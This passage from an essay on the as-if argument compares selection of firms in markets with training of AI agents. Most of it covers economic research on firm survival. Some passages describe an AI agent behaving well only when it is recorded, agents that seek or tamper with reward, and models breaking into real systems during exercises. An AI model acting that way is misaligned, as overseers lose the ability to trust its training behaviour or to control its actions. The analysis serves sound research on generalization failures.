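Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay the same throughout any training. They imagine an AI assistant that learned to arrange its user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. Booking restaurants and arranging what the user wanted were the same thing during training, so the assistant might keep booking restaurants during the pandemic, when the user would prefer a video call. A designer who thought of a pandemic could add one to the training, but there are always other features nobody has thought to vary.

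In a simulated security exercise, breaking into the target harms nobody, so an agent can do well without learning to avoid harm. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems because of a setup mistake in exercises meant to be isolated. Anthropic found that the models were reckless and tended to misread evidence that the systems were real, but it found no goals beyond the assigned task.

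The human taste for sugar is an older example. For most of our ancestors' history, sweet food was mainly ripe fruit and honey, which provided energy and so helped people survive and have children. Robson explained that selection attached the preference to food because individuals have too few offspring to learn from. Our ancestors lived in varied environments, including forests, grasslands and cold climates, but sugar was hard to get in nearly all of them, so there was little selection against wanting as much of it as possible.

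People's general abilities carried over extremely well to the modern world, where people used some of these abilities to produce sugar in large quantities. Koch and colleagues use the taste for high-calorie food, and the obesity that often follows, as an example of a proxy that no longer tracks the goal. Artificial sweeteners separate the two further, because they satisfy the taste without supplying the energy that made it useful, much as the coin agent kept running after it had passed the wall. But people can also notice the problem and eat less, so a proxy goal doesn't necessarily control everything they do.

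More varied environments could have weakened the taste for sugar if some had contained enough of it to make people ill before they had children. But however varied they are, all selecting environments must include some process that scores performance.

Suppose one delivery robot always handles parcels gently, and another does so only when the company is recording the delivery. The company records every delivery in training, so the robots get the same scores. Adding unrecorded deliveries wouldn't help, because they can't affect which robot the company keeps. If the company later checks those parcels and uses the results to choose a robot, it is scoring those deliveries too.

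The company can still hide the recording equipment. A robot that can't tell whether it is being recorded has to treat recorded and unrecorded deliveries alike. This in effect varies the signs of being scored, and it works as long as the robot can't find a sign the company missed. Hiding every sign gets harder as robots become more perceptive.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, trained a language model to answer as "Alice" about half the time and as "Bob" the other half. Alice answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, while Bob does the opposite. The researchers then rewarded the model for correct answers, using only questions labeled A. Its accuracy on these rose from 40 to 63 percent. When the same questions were labeled B, its accuracy fell from 40 percent to zero, because it almost always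 answered as Alice. The pattern also appeared in a model with 27 billion weights.

In another version, the questions had six different labels, and a model trained on three of them learned to refuse questions with the other three. So training on more labels doesn't necessarily help with the rest. Reward can thus improve behavior under the conditions it covers while making it worse elsewhere, even when the task is identical. But Barzdukas and colleagues put these behaviors into the models on purpose, so the results don't show how often ordinary training would produce them.

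The researchers also analyzed a simplified model in which training only changes how often each behavior appears. The behaviors with the highest training reward take over. If two tie for the highest reward, the one that was more common at the start extends its lead. The formula firms and the list firms, by contrast, stayed in the same proportion. So if a goal and a proxy earn the same reward, training could still increase the lead of whichever was more common at the start.

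An agent could also pursue the score itself. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that many different motives would lead an AI to score highly in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explains that seeking reward is a natural candidate for one of these motives because it is a simple goal and the agent doesn't have to work out how pursuing something else would lead to reward.

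More variety may not help here, even if it includes cases where the score differs from what the designers intended. Suppose the company's sensors occasionally record a safe delivery when the robot has left the parcel at the wrong house. A robot whose goal is to serve the customer will go to the right house, while one whose goal is a recorded delivery will leave the parcel wherever the sensors accept it. The second robot gets the reward, so selection favors it more as the number of environments with faulty sensors grows. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats the extreme case, in which an agent tampers with its own reward, as a kind of goal misgeneralization.

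A robot that seeks the record would fit the as-if prediction wherever the company keeps records, because it maximizes the quantity that selection scored. We couldn't use the prediction to tell what the robot would do with a parcel when there is no record. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* says more generally that very similar behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes afterward, depending on the motive. It also acknowledges that the selection model leaves out how an AI's motives might change when the AI reflects on them, which could happen after selection has ended.

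## Do markets test firms over enough variety?

The as-if argument began with firms, and nobody chooses the conditions under which firms are tested. Engineers training a robot can add a snowy hill to its simulator, but a firm meets whatever conditions occur while it is in business.

Some of those conditions vary widely. A grocer changes thousands of prices, hires dozens of people and buys from suppliers whose costs rise at different times. This gives it many fairly independent tests of how it handles customers, wages and costs, but far fewer of how it handles events that affect the whole economy at once, such as a war or a collapse of credit.

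### Thousands of firms in one boom

The United States had four recessions between 1985 and 2025, beginning in 1990, 2001, 2007 and 2020. A firm that opened in 1985 and was still open in 2025 had been through all four, but one that opened in 2010 had been through only the last. That recession was also a lenient test, because the government gave many firms money to keep going. Most firms don't last long enough to meet many recessions. Only a quarter of new businesses reach 15 years, according to the US labor statistics in the Strategic Management Society's *Why do so many businesses fail?*

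Having thousands of firms doesn't make up for this. Suppose each decade has a one in five chance of a credit collapse. A firm that has been open for 30 years has a 0.8³, or 51 percent, chance of never having faced one. If 10,000 firms have been open for the same 30 years, there is still a 51 percent chance that none of them has faced one. If each firm had its own history, about 4,900 of the 10,000 would have faced a collapse, and selection could have started removing the ones that handled it badly.

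The same problem affects anyone who wants to know how well a way of running a firm works. Averaging the results of *n* firms that use it is only as informative as averaging

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent results, where ρ is the correlation between any two firms' results. With 10,000 firms and a correlation of 0.2, that comes to about five. A million more firms would hardly change it, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ.

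Having many firms gives selection more rules to choose from and helps rank those rules on anything that differs from firm to firm. Firms in different countries or industries also face partly separate tests. But if ten thousand firms all survived the same long boom, their survival is evidence only about how their rules perform in that boom.

The conditions a firm starts in may also matter more than those it meets later. In *Born into chaos*, Motley, Eesley and Koo study how a business's founding conditions affect its results after its environment changes. In the Strategic Management Society's account, Motley explains that these early conditions shape a firm's internal processes, which quickly become embedded in its beliefs about how to operate. If so, a firm that has been through four recessions may still operate by what it learned in its first few years.

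### Wide and narrow niches

In *The Population Ecology of Organizations*, the sociologists Hannan and Freeman (1977) used Levins's work on fine-grained and coarse-grained environments to study when varied markets favor organizations that can cope with variety. An organization's niche width is the range of conditions in which it can do reasonably well. A specialist makes the most of a narrow range but risks failure if conditions change. A generalist accepts lower returns in exchange for security, often by keeping spare capacity that looks wasteful when conditions are stable.

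Suppose a seaside restaurant that serves only tourists makes $10,000 in a good month and loses $6,000 in a bad one, and its owners take out any cash above $30,000. Another restaurant serves both tourists and locals and makes $1,000 every month. If good and bad months alternate, the tourist restaurant does better, averaging $2,000 a month. If good and bad conditions each last a year, it runs out of money in the fifth month of the first bad year. The mix of good and bad months is the same in both markets, but quick changes favor the specialist and slow ones favor the generalist. If serving both groups reduced profits less, so that the generalist made $3,000 every month, it would do better in both markets.

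So a market can vary widely without favoring generalists if each bad spell is short enough for specialists to wait out. This makes the amount of fluctuation in a firm's surroundings an unreliable measure of how broad selection has been.

The 1977 article contained no data, but Freeman and Hannan (1983) tested the theory in *Niche Width and the Dynamics of Organizational Populations*. They followed nearly a thousand restaurants in 18 California cities for about three years, and used sales in each city to judge the size and speed of fluctuations. Specialists survived better where large fluctuations passed quickly, while generalists had the advantage where large fluctuations lasted longer.

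This is reasonable evidence that the time scale of change affects which restaurants survive, though it comes from one industry over a short period. It is much weaker evidence for the reply from breadth. A restaurant with a long menu and long opening hours is a generalist in Hannan and Freeman's sense, but it may only have a longer list of fixed responses. When many governments closed dining rooms in 2020, restaurants needed a way to sell food to people who couldn't come in, and years of serving both tourists and locals wouldn't necessarily have given them one.

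Dobrev, Kim and Hannan (2001), in *Dynamics of Niche Width and Resource Partitioning*, studied car makers in France, Germany and Great Britain. They propose that a wide niche spreads a firm's risks and gives it economies of scale, but also exposes it to intense competition. A generalist that adapts well could therefore still fail because the middle of its market is crowded.

### Survivors of hard times

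Harsh conditions may substitute for varied ones when variety is scarce. Swaminathan (1996), in *Environmental conditions at founding and organizational mortality*, found that American breweries and Argentine newspapers founded in adverse conditions failed more often at first. Beyond a certain age, though, the survivors failed less often than organizations of the same age that had started in easier times.

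This might mean that the survivors learned from hardship, but it could also happen if none of them learned anything. Suppose half of all new breweries are sturdy and half are frail. In ordinary years, 5 percent of the sturdy ones and 20 percent of the frail ones fail. In hard years, 10 percent of the sturdy ones and 50 percent of the frail ones fail.

| First three years | Breweries still open | Sturdy share of survivors | Failure rate in the next ordinary year |
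|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68 percent | 63 percent | 10.6 percent |
| Hard | 43 percent | 85 percent | 7.2 percent |

The breweries that survive the hard years do better because fewer frail ones remain. Swaminathan also assumes that organizations differ in hidden frailty, and combines this with learning by the whole population.

A lender can use this result whichever explanation is right, since a brewery that has survived a bad start is less risky to lend to than one that never had a bad start. But in later years the survivors were still selling beer in America or newspapers in Argentina. Conditions may have become easier or harder, but the evidence doesn't show how these firms would have done in another business.

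Barnett and Pontikes (2008), in *The Red Queen, Success Bias, and Organizational Inertia*, looked at firms that did change business. They studied computer makers, including makers of midrange computers and microcomputers. The Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass* has to keep running to stay in the same place. Similarly, a firm that improves pushes its rivals to improve, so they all get better without any of them getting ahead. Barnett and Pontikes used each firm's history of competition to predict whether it would fail and whether it would enter a new market.

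Past competition made computer makers more likely to survive in the same market, but made entering a new one riskier. A firm that has spent years adapting to one kind of customer and rival has more to change when it moves. Something similar happened in the pricing example, where selection at a constant cost worked against the firms best prepared for a different cost.

These firms' managers were also especially inclined to make such moves. Barnett and Pontikes think managers overestimate their organization's ability to change because they infer it from past competitive success. In effect, the managers apply the as-if argument to their own firm and take survival in one market as evidence of a general ability to succeed.

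All this is consistent with the reply from breadth, because these firms had faced intense competition in one market rather than moderate competition in many. It suggests that intense selection can't substitute for varied selection, and markets supply intense selection much more readily than varied selection.

### What a proof of market selection needs

Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, worked out when competition leaves only profit maximizers. In their basic model, each firm has one owner, who decides each year how much money to spend and how much to put back into the business. The firm buys this year's inputs with money kept from last year's sales, and nobody can borrow or invest in someone else's firm.

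Two things determine which firms last: the return on each dollar invested and the owner's patience, meaning how much the owner values next year's consumption compared with this year's. To compare firm B with firm A, take

(B's patience × B's return) ÷ (A's patience × A's return)

for each year and multiply the results together. If the product shrinks toward zero, B's share of all capital does too.

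An owner's patience can make up for a firm's inefficiency. If a maximizing firm returns $1.10 per dollar and its owner's patience is 0.90, the two multiply to 0.99. For a firm that returns only $1.06 but whose owner's patience is 0.95, the product is 1.007, so this firm eventually drives the maximizer out.

With equally patient owners and the same technology, the maximizer wins, provided the other firm does worse by at least some fixed percentage infinitely often. Suppose the other firm earns 5 percent less than the maximizer in one year out of ten and the same amount in the other years. If the two start at equal size and their owners reinvest the same fraction of revenue, it is still 77 percent of the maximizer's size after 50 years, and 8 percent after 500. But if the conditions that expose its weakness come up only twice, it stays at about 90 percent of the maximizer's size forever.

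The limit that Nelson and Winter described is therefore part of the theorem, and even a weakness that shows up repeatedly may take centuries to disappear.

The model's environment is also steady. The available technologies are fixed, workers supply the same inputs every year, and there are no random shocks. Prices do change, but everyone foresees them perfectly. A firm with perfect foresight never faces an unexpected situation, so we can't infer from the theorem how a survivor would cope with one.

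When profits are random, the policy most likely to keep a firm alive is not the one that maximizes expected profit for its owners. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed this in 1999, as *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) explains. A firm that maximizes expected profit pays out earnings above a certain level, so a long enough run of losses can always bankrupt it. Suppose that one year in five is bad and the firm can survive four bad years in a row. The chance that any given five years are all bad is only 1 in 3,125, but over a long enough history such a run is almost certain. The firms that last longest hold back more money than a maximizer would, so an observer would predict the survivors better by assuming that they act to avoid ruin than by assuming that they maximize expected profit.

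### Rivals as part of the environment

Firms can create varied conditions for each other even without outside shocks. In one example in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, one firm makes mostly good X, another makes mostly good Y, and customers want the two in nearly fixed proportions. If the first firm grows too large, there is too much X, the price of X collapses and the firm shrinks. The second firm then grows too large, and the same thing happens with Y. This cycle occurs over a range of strengths of the customers' preference, and at one of them the first firm's share of all investment alternates between about 36 and 79 percent. Both firms maximize profit given the money they have, yet the market never settles at the equilibrium economic theory predicts.

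Blume and Easley then added two less efficient firms. The original two could beat any output of either new firm by splitting the same inputs between them in the right way. But when customers were insistent enough about the proportions in which they bought the goods, only the two inefficient firms survived. A newcomer that then entered with the technology of one of the efficient firms lost its money, even when it started with a third of all the capital.

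Each inefficient firm makes a more even mix of X and Y than the efficient firm nearest to it, so price swings hurt it less. The inefficient firms resemble Hannan and Freeman's generalists. Selection favored them because prices fluctuated in a pattern that the firms themselves had produced. If the two efficient firms had merged and divided their capital sensibly, they would have driven the others out.

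Investors might solve this by moving money to whichever firm will do best. Blume and Easley show that this works immediately if all investors foresee returns correctly, but then there is no selection, because bad firms are never funded and so never open.

If some investors are wrong, the outcome depends on what the others know. Blume and Easley distinguish two kinds of correct expectation. An investor with "narrow-sense" rational expectations forecasts the prices that would hold if everyone were rational, which is correct in the usual equilibrium. An investor with "wide-sense" rational expectations takes account of who is actually in the market, and so forecasts correctly whatever the others do. The difference is much like that between a fixed response and a general capacity.

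In one of Blume and Easley's examples, a rational investor with narrow-sense expectations competes with an irrational one who puts 87.5 percent of savings into one good firm and the rest into an inefficient firm. The rational investor takes over only if they start with more than about 99.94 percent of the wealth. Below that, both investors keep some wealth and the inefficient firm stays open. This threshold depends on the investment rule chosen for the example, and other rules can let the rational investor take over from any starting share. Investors with wide-sense expectations drive out the backers of bad firms in the paper's examples. But Blume and Easley find it unreasonable to assume that such investors exist, because each would have to know exactly how everyone else would be wrong.

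### A defender who accepts the limit

Some defenders of maximizing models never expected them to work everywhere. Lucas (1986), in *Adaptive Behavior and Economic Theory*, treats economics as the study of "decision rules that are steady states of some adaptive process". People try things, keep what works over a range of situations, and with experience eventually stop changing their rules much. Economic theory describes the rules they end up with, but Lucas concedes that it doesn't usefully describe how they got there.

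On this view, an economist can expect maximizing behavior from a shopkeeper setting prices for the thousandth time, but has much less reason to expect it after a change that nobody in the trade has lived through. Lucas describes individuals learning rather than markets removing firms, but both processes need conditions to repeat.

Lucas's main example is the quantity theory of money, which holds that prices rise in step with the amount of money. The theory fits many countries well but may fail during hyperinflations, when prices can double within days. Lucas counts this almost in its favor, since the theory holds under ordinary conditions and breaks down only where he thinks it should. He compares it to Newton's theory of gravitation, which is extremely useful within its range.

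In *Comments*, a reply to Lucas and Kenneth Arrow, Zeckhauser (1986) accepts most of this but asks whether Lucas wouldn't have been happier if the theory had held in extreme conditions too. The question has some force, because if an economist decides only afterward which failures "ought" to have happened, no observation can count against the theory. Newton's theory doesn't have this problem because physicists can calculate in advance how far off it will be at a given speed. Economists have no similar way to calculate how far a new situation lies outside a firm's experience.

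Zeckhauser also points out that Lucas needs a way to decide which situations are similar enough to call for the same behavior. A professor who has spent decades paying the marked price in shops may also accept whatever salary the dean offers, even though the dean might have negotiated. The professor has plenty of experience with prices, but from the wrong kind of situation. The delivery robot made the same kind of mistake when it took pale limestone for snow.

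Zeckhauser suggests that the maximizing model describes behavior best when situations recur and the alternatives are clear, and worse when decisions are unique. People seem to do much better at everyday choices than at choosing a spouse, an occupation or a retirement plan, though Zeckhauser admits the evidence is anecdotal. Mistakes are also more likely to be corrected when someone else can profit from them. If a local shop sets foolish prices, a chain can open next door and take its customers. But many Harvard professors spent less than an hour choosing a retirement plan, and it is hard to see how a rival could have made money from that, so nothing corrected the mistake.

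### Managers who reason and copy

The obvious reply is that firms are run by people. A list of prices stays the same when the cost jumps to 80, but a manager can notice the jump and raise the price, or at least look at what other firms charge.

Alchian counted imitation among the ways firms adapt, and it can change an individual firm's behavior, which selection alone can't. After the jump to 80, a list firm with 900 in the bank and losses of 300 a year has three years to notice that the formula firms are doing better and copy their price of 90. If it does, it starts making 100, as they do. The prediction about the population then also becomes true of the individual firm, because it now behaves like the firms that would otherwise have replaced it.

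But a firm can copy a price without learning the method behind it. If the cost later falls to 60, the best price is 80, for a profit of 400. A firm that still charges the copied 90 makes 300 until it copies again. Imitation also works only if some firm already charges the right price. If every firm in the industry had copied the same successful list while the cost was steady, none would know what to charge at a cost of 80.

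Reasoning doesn't have that limitation, but researchers disagree about how much of it happens in firms. According to Winter, researchers at what is now Carnegie Mellon University found in the 1950s and 1960s that large firms set prices and output mostly by standard procedures, without working out the best choice each time. The people with the strongest interest in profit are usually at the top, far from these decisions, and may be wise to let the firm run on "automatic pilot" while they attend to other things. Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss objected in 2005 that explanations based on routines neglect individuals. Winter agrees that managers deliberately design many routines, but cites psychological research showing that frequently repeated behavior becomes automatic even if it began with careful thought. The reasoning that went into a routine ten years ago was therefore based on the conditions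 at that time.

When managers do think about a new situation, they use an ability that probably came from human evolution, schooling and work elsewhere, rather than from selection among firms. A language model trained on poker similarly draws on abilities it learned from earlier training on text. Managers' abilities can make a firm far more adaptable than its history would suggest, so its survival record is the wrong evidence for judging its adaptability. A lender can learn more about how a firm would handle a new kind of crisis by asking who runs it, what else they have dealt with and whether they have the authority to override its routines.

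Even a careful reasoner can leave out the possibility that matters. Zeckhauser tells a story about the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who gave a lecture on fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways something can go wrong. Raiffa's example was a car that won't start. Afterward he got into his rental car and couldn't start it because he was in the wrong car, a possibility he had left off his diagram. Zeckhauser adds that the less familiar a situation is, the more of its possible outcomes people are unable to list beforehand.
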